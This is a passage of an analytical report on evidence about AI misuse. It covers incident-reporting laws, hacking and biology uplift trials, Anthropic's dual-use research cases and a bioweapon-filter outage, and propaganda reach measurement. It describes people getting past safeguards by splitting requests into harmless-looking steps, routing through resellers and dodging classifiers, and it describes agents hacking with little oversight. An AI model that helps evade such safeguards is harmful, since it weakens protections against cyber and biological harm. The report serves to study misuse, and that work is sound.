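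California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable) must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. LawAI wrote in January that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under the law. Newer models have probably brought in others since then.

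The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most misuse. It covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers injuries or deaths from stolen models or a loss of control, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Extortion, propaganda and espionage on the scale of the published cases would normally fall well below the threshold, and so would a failed rocket test.

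Californians can't read the individual reports either. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services must write an annual anonymised summary for the governor and legislature. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, these summaries must begin by 1 January 2027.

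New York's RAISE Act will require developers to disclose safety incidents within 72 hours once it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law and put the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of rules and enforcement. The governor also tried to reduce companies' fear of liability. According to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), a company that reports an incident can separate what it controlled from what third parties did.

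These laws will therefore add few case studies to those that companies already publish, but California's summaries could help show whether voluntary reports omit serious cases. If a summary counted three incidents in a year when companies had published nothing of similar severity, the public would learn that such cases had been left out, but not what AI had contributed to them.

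## What controlled trials of hacking found

Company reports and legal filings describe only people who had AI. Controlled uplift studies also include people who didn't, so they can estimate how much difference AI made. The most direct evidence on hacking comes from a RAND trial commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

### The RAND trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI, and the other half were a control group without it. Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. AISI wanted to know how much AI helps attackers below expert level, so the trial wasn't designed to measure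 how much it helps elite hackers.

The AI users worked with chatbots running leading models of the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They included three attack chains, each a series of steps forming a complete attack.

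AI made little measurable difference to whether people finished a chain. The effects were generally not statistically significant at any skill level, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

Novices gained most on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. AI gave the novices some mixture of basic knowledge and motivation to keep going. If would-be criminals respond in the same way, AI may increase the number of people who start and persist with an attack more than it increases each one's chance of success.

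Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The differences are also harder to interpret than the completion rates, because random assignment makes the full groups comparable but not the people in each who finished. If AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the 2.2 figure would understate the time AI saved.

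Half of the AI users had a model refuse to answer them, and 40 percent of those users needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help people got from models with working safeguards. A criminal who used an open-weight model with weaker safeguards, or who had learned to make requests sound innocent, might have got more help from an equally capable model.

### What "not significant" leaves open

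A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. A trial that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that AI helped, but it hasn't ruled that out either. The size of the effect it could have missed depends mainly on the number of participants.

The RAND trial had 157 participants, but dividing them by both AI access and skill leaves small groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 39 novices had AI and 39 didn't, and that 20 percent of those without it finished the easiest chain. An 18-point gain would mean that 38 percent of those with AI finished. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, would run from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 38. The result would therefore be compatible both with AI being useless to novices and with it nearly tripling their success rate.

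The table shows the smallest improvement on a 20 percent success rate that a trial would detect four times in five.

| People in each group | Gain needed |
|---|---|
| 39 (novices only, in the invented example) | 29 points |
| 78 (all of RAND's participants) | 20 points |
| 1,100 | 5 points |

If AI really added 18 points for novices, a trial with 39 people in each group would fail to detect the effect more than half the time. The 13-point difference between AI's effects on novices and on technical participants is even less certain, because it is the difference between two uncertain estimates. With groups this size, its margin of error would be nearly 30 points, so it is only weak evidence that AI helps beginners most.

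The results on the harder chains are more informative. If the chatbots had enabled most people to finish those chains, even a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected it. But the trial could not rule out occasional successes. If none of 78 AI users had finished, the true success rate could still have been about 4 percent, which would mean 400 successes among 10,000 would-be attackers.

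A smaller experiment did find a significant effect by counting partial progress. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight simple hacking tasks, using either code written by language models from mid-2025 or only the internet. People with the AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

A second analysis, which combined separate results for the eight tasks, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59 percent chance that a random person with the code would do better than a random person without it, with an interval from 46 to 72 percent. That interval includes 50 percent, which would mean no difference.

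The two experiments are compatible, because counting steps can reveal gains too small to change the number of completed attacks. RAND also found most of its uplift in the early steps. But an intruder who gets one step further and then gives up may do no extra damage. Che and colleagues also found that models rarely refused when someone split a harmful job into harmless-looking steps, so more experienced users might have avoided many of the refusals in RAND's trial.

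### The retest with an agent

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, and all the challenges together cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers provided only minimal oversight, to work around stalled processes.

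Some of the times and costs may be slightly too low, because at least one model used progress that a different model had already made on a target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a danger in itself, because criminals' agents could exploit systems that a company had only partly repaired after an earlier attack.

The retest shows what AI can do with very little human help. It isn't a controlled uplift study, because RAND didn't give Claude Code to one group of novices and withhold it from another. The researchers who ran the test had also worked on the original trial, so they knew the challenges well and were better able than a beginner to notice when an agent was stuck.

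The control group from the original trial can partly fill the gap. People without AI almost never finished the harder chains, and they would probably not do much better now. If every novice could get the same results from Claude Code as the researchers did, uplift on those chains would be close to 100 percentage points. If only half managed to install the program and keep it running, uplift would be closer to 50 points, still far more than the trial found for chatbots on any chain. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but only a test with novices would show how many manage that.

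In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), researchers asked one beginner to work with a hacking agent, followed this person for almost a year, and used 29 entrants in an earlier competition as the comparison. Because they studied only one person, they could not separate the agent's contribution from the person's own talent and practice.

### Why published cases look stronger than the trial

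In the published cases, people using AI broke into many real organisations, but most people with AI in RAND's trial could not finish a difficult exercise. Some explanations for this difference imply that AI is more useful to attackers than the trial suggests. Others imply only that the attackers in the published cases achieved more than the trial's participants, and they might have done so without AI.

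Newer models probably explain much of the contrast with cases from 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 percent of the easy challenges and 17 percent of the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level.

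AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports an even sharper change on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary users might not get these results.

But the use of newer models can't explain the best-known cases from 2025. The extortionist with 17 potential victims and the operators of GTG-1002 used models from about the same period as those in the trial. They also used Claude Code, while RAND's participants had chatbots. A novice with a chatbot can fail at understanding the advice, carrying it out or reporting back what went wrong, while an agent can do all of this itself.

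RAND's retest can't show how much of the improvement came from using an agent, because the researchers changed both the model and how they used it at once. Running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would separate the two effects. Still, the combination of newer models and agents is the best-supported explanation for the contrast, since results on the same tasks went from almost universal failure to complete success.

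Attackers' skill may explain their success, but it doesn't imply that AI gave them more uplift. In November 2025 Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, gave the same challenges to 156 teams with AI agents and 1,337 human-only teams. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams overall, but at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5 percent.

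Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box calls the event a controlled comparison, but the teams registered themselves, so those with AI may have differed in other ways. If the pattern is real, a case study of an expert will tend to describe an impressive operation in which AI made relatively little difference. Skill isn't always necessary, either. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a novice who breached 14 companies.

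Motivation could also reduce uplift. Someone hoping for a $500,000 ransom has more reason to persist than a participant in an experiment. If chatbots helped RAND's novices partly by encouraging them to continue, they might help an already determined criminal less.

Real attackers also have more time. RAND's participants had eight hours, while the hacktivist behind GTG-50029 had a month. People without AI also benefit from extra time, so it doesn't necessarily increase uplift, but agents can make good use of it. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models and finds that each doubling of the computing budget brought similar further progress, with no sign of levelling off.

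The Zero Energy results show how much a time limit can matter. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. With an eight-hour limit, AISI would have recorded either model's typical run as a failure.

More time also lets an attacker try more targets. Suppose AI raises someone's chance of breaking into any one organisation from 2 to 5 percent. A trial the size of RAND's would usually miss that 3-point difference. But over 30 independent attempts, the chance of getting into at least one organisation would rise from 45 to 79 percent. An effect too small for the trial to detect could therefore matter a great deal to a criminal who is willing to attack any organisation.

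Real targets can be harder or easier than the exercises. The systems in RAND's retest had no active defenders. AISI acknowledged that its simulated networks lacked them too, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no security team watched for intruders. Zorz reports that a mistake in its router settings let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. A well-run company might have stopped some of these attacks.

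But many organisations are not well run, and criminals can look for the weakest. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the weaknesses attackers were exploiting with AI were not new. Earlier in the year, AI models from four companies had reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. A novice with AI may therefore be able to do more to a careless company than RAND's harder chains suggest. The retest may also overestimate what an agent can do to a careful company.

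Selective publication would make the cases look stronger even if the people and targets were identical. Suppose a company had watched the 39 novices with AI in the invented example and published a case study of everyone who finished the easiest chain. It would have about 15 true stories of beginners completing an attack with AI, but about 8 of those people would have succeeded without it. The 24 novices who failed despite having AI would not appear.

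AI companies report some failures, as Anthropic did for GTG-1002, but they don't publish the total number of failed operations, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

### How quickly the results age

Aguirre and colleagues published their results on 28 May 2026, four months after the trial ended. RAND published the retest four weeks later. By then, the finding that AI users nearly always failed the harder challenges was true of 2025 chatbots but not of agents that anyone could buy.

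AISI tracks this progress with a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In February 2026, AISI shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models surpassed its projections.

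If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would have grown roughly fourfold between August 2025, when the newest models in RAND's trial were current, and the publication of the results. By December 2026, the growth would have been more than tenfold. Uplift didn't necessarily grow at the same rate. AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors of performance, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete some that people find hard.

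Results for people without AI become outdated much more slowly than results for people with it, so the old control group was still useful for interpreting the retest. A finding that AI doesn't help also tends to become outdated sooner than a finding that it does, because a better model can overturn the first but will usually strengthen the second. Better safeguards could reverse this for a particular company's model. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) compared the advice of 2025 and 2026 models and found that biology trials become outdated in a similar way.

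No randomised trial of hacking with human participants appears to have come out in the second half of 2026. AISI's Zero Energy test didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The closest human data come from Hack The Box's 2026 competition, where 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, compared with 16 of the next 75, according to Pogorelec.

The median solve came 13.8 hours into the event, compared with 26 hours two years earlier, and the number of teams that solved every challenge rose from 2 to 15. AI may have caused part of this improvement, but the challenges and participants had also changed, and the strongest teams may have been the first to adopt agents.

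At AISI's estimated pace, the time horizon would have grown by about 80 percent in the four months between the end of RAND's trial and its publication. Researchers could keep a trial more current by repeating only the AI group's part whenever a much better model appears and reusing the existing control results. This would be quicker than starting again, but the new participants would need to be similar in skill to the old ones, and the control results would eventually become outdated.

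## Biological research: the disclosed cases and the trials

The published evidence on biology also consists of company cases and controlled trials. Most trials tested beginners on tasks with known solutions, while the five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 are about trained scientists doing new research. None of these cases involves an attack.

### The five projects

All five accounts concern working scientists who got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, often through resellers. Anthropic described them as "using our models in ways that could support biological weapons development", but said it was not asserting that any of them intended harm.

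In May 2026, a blocked request for help with a grant application exposed the reseller platform for life scientists. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property, on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic later saw Claude editing documents about the same research and inferred that the project had gone beyond a proposal. Anthropic did not estimate uplift. The classifier had blocked all the exchanges about the original application, so the only help with the virus research that Anthropic described was the later editing.

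The bird-flu researcher, who was studying how the virus adapts to mammals and why it causes severe disease, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic thought the plan was at a very early stage. It inferred from the labels on some data files that the research group probably had physical samples of the virus, and concluded that active laboratory programmes of this kind exist. That is a lot to infer from file labels, although the researcher's institution was credible.

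This is the only case with an explicit estimate of uplift. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design", which is an odd description because coming up with a study and designing it are not clerical work. It based the estimate partly on its knowledge that the two weak models involved can't do expert-level biology. The estimate may well be right, but Anthropic didn't explain how it separated Claude's contribution from the researcher's. A low estimate also supports the company's case for its safeguards.

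Claude's contribution looks largest in the third case. A customer of a reseller used Opus 5, a much newer model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The project would study how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox, evade the immune system. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. The classifier allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic noted that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences, but gave no estimate of uplift. The application described a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities, whose staff could presumably have written a proposal themselves. AI certainly made the writing faster, but whether it improved the science depends on what hypothesis they would have chosen without it.

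The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One used Claude to build a catalogue of venom compounds and software for designing new ones, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. Some of the compounds act on targets involved in paralysis, and Anthropic inferred that the same tools could produce harmful substances. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude, asking it to be vague about the identities of the toxin and viral proteins. Anthropic took this as deliberate concealment. It probably was, but scientists also conceal unpublished work from competitors, and a state programme may have its own confidentiality rules. Anthropic didn't estimate uplift for either researcher.

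### What intent can and can't settle

Biological research is often dual use, meaning the same work can be used for good or harm. Research on how a virus might adapt to people can help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early, but can also show someone how to make one.

Even the scientists may not know which purpose their work serves. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A researcher's chats with Claude could therefore be sincere and still contribute to a weapon.

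If a careful weapons scientist and a vaccine scientist would ask Claude the same questions, an investigator can't tell from the questions which one is asking. Innocent-looking conversations are therefore weak evidence of either safety or danger. Suspicion has to rest on other evidence, and Anthropic relied mainly on the institutions involved and on the researchers' efforts to hide.

The hiding is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer service has to disguise their location to use Claude for any purpose. Avoiding the biology filters is somewhat more suspicious, but those filters restrict a wide range of dual-use questions on the newest models, so legitimate virologists also have a reason to avoid them. The platform's developer told Claude that the rerouting code was for dealing with excessive refusals, and that may have been true for many customers.

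An investigator can learn more from the institution. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told the New York Times that the company didn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", but that gain-of-function work at a military institute was concerning. Military institutes also study diseases to protect soldiers, so how concerning such work is depends largely on the country. Andrew Weber, a former American defence official who reviewed the findings before publication, said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries in its cases, so readers can't tell whether any of those three were involved.

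Anthropic also worried about laboratory accidents, which can happen to scientists with good intentions. If AI speeds up risky research, it could increase the number of accidents even if nobody builds a weapon.

### The headlines and the sweep

Several news outlets reported possible dual-use research as weapons development. Leong's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, makes this claim, although the article's summary refers only to potentially dangerous research. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) presents both the motive and the activity as established fact. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says in its opening sentence that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons.

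Other outlets were more careful. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) adds that the misuse "could have supported biological weapons", which is close to Anthropic's own wording. The New York Times story by Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, explains the uncertainty well. But it calls the cases "potential plots", and a plot requires an intention Anthropic had expressly declined to assert.

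The exaggeration came from reviewers of the findings as well as from journalists. Weber told Volz that the findings were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, spoke of bad actors covertly trying to improve their chances of building pathogens. Both may have had good reasons for their views, but the published cases don't establish either claim. Anthropic had also listed the cases under biological misuse in a report about threat actors, so a hurried reader could easily have missed the disclaimer.

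Anthropic's own conclusion was much narrower. It thought the cases showed that states of concern were supporting substantial dual-use research, and that the researchers routinely evaded Anthropic's controls to use Claude. It wrote that the cases were not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

Anthropic's 30-day sweep supports this more modest reading, since most of the roughly 35 research efforts were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. At most about 17 could have been worrying, and perhaps far fewer. In the dual-use cases, Claude's help ranged from organising documents to actually speeding up the research. Anthropic didn't say how many projects fell at each end of that range, which would have been the most useful figure for judging uplift.

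### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. It ran for eight weeks in summer 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, although half were studying a biological subject. They attempted five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers trained them in safety and in using AI, but gave them only goals for the tasks, not instructions.

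The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so automatic filters didn't block their answers.

The main test was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is very imprecise. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

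Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is less reliable than the planned test, but it uses much more of the data. The model gave a ratio of 1.32 for completing the three central tasks together. Slightly fewer AI users had completed them, but the estimate also reflected AI users' better results elsewhere. If the ratio of 1.32 is right, AI would raise the completion rate from 6.6 to about 9 percent.

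The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants. It was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because people had dropped out of both groups, perhaps for different reasons. AI users also generally got further through the tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which resembles the early gains in RAND's hacking trial.

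Other findings help explain why the gains were small. The AI users asked for laboratory materials sooner than people without AI, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including the AI models. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that the models would have helped.

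The trial therefore gives some reassurance about beginners using mid-2025 models, since it makes a very large effect on such tasks unlikely. It gives much less reassurance about late-2026 models, because biology trials go out of date much as hacking trials do. Five beginners also completed the central tasks in eight weeks with only the internet, so some can succeed without a model.

### Novices at a computer

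AI helped novices far more with work done entirely on a computer. In Zhang and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so some users were evidently making the answers worse.

The contrast with the laboratory trial makes sense because a computer-based question requires only a correct answer, while someone in a laboratory also has to find the right materials, handle them properly and notice when something has gone wrong. A high score on a biology test is therefore weak evidence that a beginner could carry out the work.

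Writing a plan falls between the two. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for Amazon in which non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Participants in the biological part had taken at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group planned without AI, another with it, and a third without it before revising the plan with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

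The design separates helping someone produce a plan from helping them improve one they already have, which most studies mix together. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. In the other fields, including biology, the experts also sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, so good instructions didn't necessarily mean the AI had added much to what people could find with a search engine. An earlier RAND study, using models from the summer of 2023, had also found no significant difference in quality between biological attack plans made with and without AI.

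### Tests with trained scientists

AI developers have tested experts as well, and usually publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. These results are more relevant to Anthropic's five cases, but they too are about written work.

The trials suggest that experts can gain a good deal from AI. In an early study (2024), OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists gained 0.88 points from AI and the students 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports that experts with the model did 1.97 times as well as experts with only the internet on a written task about reconstructing a virus. In a trial described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), biologists with doctorates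 wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those without it 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders didn't consider even the best plan fully workable.

In RAND's hacking trial, by contrast, beginners appeared to gain more than technical people. Experts in biology may benefit more because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. The evidence for this is weak because the studies used different models, tasks and scoring systems. The companies also ran these tests on their own models, and nobody tried out the plans.

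The companies' judgements of their newest models are less reassuring. Anthropic believes its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It no longer gives that assurance about its current models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought the published tests of Mythos 5 appeared to show considerable uplift. He criticised Anthropic for playing this down by pointing to the model's weaknesses in generating ideas and in strategic judgement, but acknowledged that the company had put very strict filters on biology.

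Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also changed the company's threshold for models that could help people develop new biological or chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Significant uplift sounds very close to what the old threshold covered, so being below the new threshold doesn't mean that a model offers little help.

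### Why the trials can't settle the cases

The main trials overlap little with the published cases, as the table shows. Each cell gives the result without AI, followed by the result with it.

| | Written or computer-based work | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | About 5 percent, then 17 percent accuracy (Zhang and colleagues) | 6.6 percent, then 5.2 percent completed the central tasks (Hong and colleagues) |
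| Trained scientists | Average score of 0.37, then 0.64 (Mythos Preview system card) | No controlled trial had appeared by mid-2026 |

Anthropic's cases concern trained scientists, at least some of whom were probably doing laboratory work. Results for novices can't simply replace the missing trial of such scientists. A novice may fail because of clumsy technique, which a chatbot can do little about. A virologist has the technique but may lack time, ideas or skill in data analysis, which a chatbot can supply. But the virologist would also achieve much more than a novice without AI, so the ratio of results with AI to results without it could be small even if the help were excellent. Hong and colleagues checked whether people with more biology experience benefited more and found no clear difference, but nearly all their participants were near the bottom of the experience scale.

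The trials also used tasks with known solutions, so graders could tell success from failure. The researchers in the five cases were trying to find out something new, and there was no known answer to check their hypotheses against. It may take years of experiments to learn whether Claude's suggestion was better than the one the scientist would have tried.

How much AI speeds up research depends on the kind of help it gives. Suppose a project takes 24 months, with five spent on reading, planning and writing and 19 on experiments. If AI cuts the five months to two weeks, the project still takes 19.5 months and finishes only 1.2 times as fast. If AI also picks out a better experiment and halves the laboratory work, the project takes ten months and finishes 2.4 times as fast. Most of the uplift would therefore have to come from the quality of the ideas in an application, rather than from drafting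 it in an hour. Mowshowitz notes that in the estimates Anthropic collected for biotechnology, AI was not yet speeding up development much, partly because physical work remained the bottleneck.

Researchers could run the missing trial on a harmless problem. They could randomly assign experienced scientists to work with or without AI for several months, then have experts judge the results without knowing who had used AI. The trial would be expensive, and the models would probably be out of date before it ended. It would be cheaper to have independent virologists read a sample of the conversations in Anthropic's cases and mark which of Claude's suggestions a competent researcher would have thought of anyway. Their judgements would still be opinions, but better evidence than a one-line estimate from the company that sells the model.

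### A search of 133 million exchanges

Published cases of misuse come without a total for the traffic they were drawn from, but a mistake at Anthropic led to a search of traffic whose size is known. The company hires contractors through outside vendors to chat with its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's account of the August risk report, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on this traffic from May 2025 until April 2026, because a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

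Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual use.

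Finding no misuse in a whole body of traffic is more informative than finding none in a selection of cases. If the review would have caught every misuser, finding none among 50,000 people would make it unlikely that more than about 6 in 100,000 such contractors were misusing the models for biological harm. If it would have caught only one in ten, that limit rises to about 60 in 100,000. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

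The result depends heavily on what the reviewer, Sonnet 5, could recognise. It screened for harmful biological content, but several of the September cases looked like ordinary science until investigators learned who was involved. A similar project in the contractors' chats could easily have passed the review. The safety-testing transcripts are also a weak point, because Anthropic acknowledged that a threat actor could probably have been hired by a vendor to do that kind of work. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from the 378 flagged ones, finding nothing wrong in them would still be compatible with about 35 bad ones among the 378.

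Contractors are also very different from people who seek out an AI model to help with a weapon. They were paid to do other work, and most of them probably didn't know that the filters were off. The review gives some evidence of how often people with unfiltered access happen to misuse it, but very little of what a determined group would do with it.

Anthropic was somewhat reassured that most of the conversations were short, since it expects sustained help to be more dangerous than a single exchange. Mowshowitz agrees in general, but argues that a group might be stuck on only one or two problems, so a single good answer could make a substantial difference. The expert trials can't resolve this disagreement because they graded whole plans and did not test what happens when a capable team gets past the one step it couldn't manage.

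## Propaganda and fraud: output, reach and effect

Propaganda and fraud work only if people respond to them. To judge what AI adds, we need to know how much material it produced, how many people saw it, and whether it changed their beliefs or cost them money. An AI company can count the output in its own logs, but it has to search other companies' platforms to find the audience, and it rarely learns what the audience came to believe or what victims paid. Anthropic acknowledges that it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live.

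### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic and OpenAI both grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, an investigator, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020 and later joined OpenAI. An operation moves up the scale as its content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

| Category | What investigators must find |
|---|---|
| One | Activity on one platform, with no spread beyond the community where it began |
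| Two | Spread on one platform, or activity on several platforms with no spread to real users |
| Three | Activity on several platforms, with spread to real users |
| Four | Pickup by media outside social platforms, such as newspapers or radio |
| Five | Amplification by a politician, celebrity or other prominent person |
| Six | A change in policy, other concrete action or a call for violence |

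The scale measures reach only roughly because it doesn't count people. A single politician's remark can lift an operation to Category Five, while a post that a million people see on one platform stays in Category Two. The scale also doesn't measure persuasion. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) treats fact-checks and official denials as signs that a story has reached a wider audience. That is reasonable for reach, but a good fact-check may also leave readers less inclined to believe the story.

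The scale is poorly suited to operations aimed at a few people, because it doesn't account for how much easier it may be to influence someone who thinks a trusted friend is writing than someone scrolling past a post. Anthropic found one such operation, linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, in which Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two.

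Companies also apply the categories unevenly, so a difference of one category between two cases means little. Anthropic gave Category Three to the propagandist in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts, because videos matching the output appeared on several platforms. It found no evidence that the videos had reached a wider audience. An operation that targeted Malaysia with about a thousand fake accounts got Category Two, although it also ran on several platforms without any sign of spread.

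View and follower counts can also mislead. The Istanbul company behind the operation in Malaysia sold access to a platform that let users choose how many fake views to give a target. Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. In another case, OpenAI found a propaganda account with 17,000 followers that someone had probably hijacked and renamed, in which case the followers had never chosen to read propaganda.

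### Large output, small audience

The clearest example of high output with low reach is a commercial network that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 invented news sites. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and adapted others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 fake accounts posted comments. Most of the content attracted little visible response, and Anthropic rated the network Category Two.

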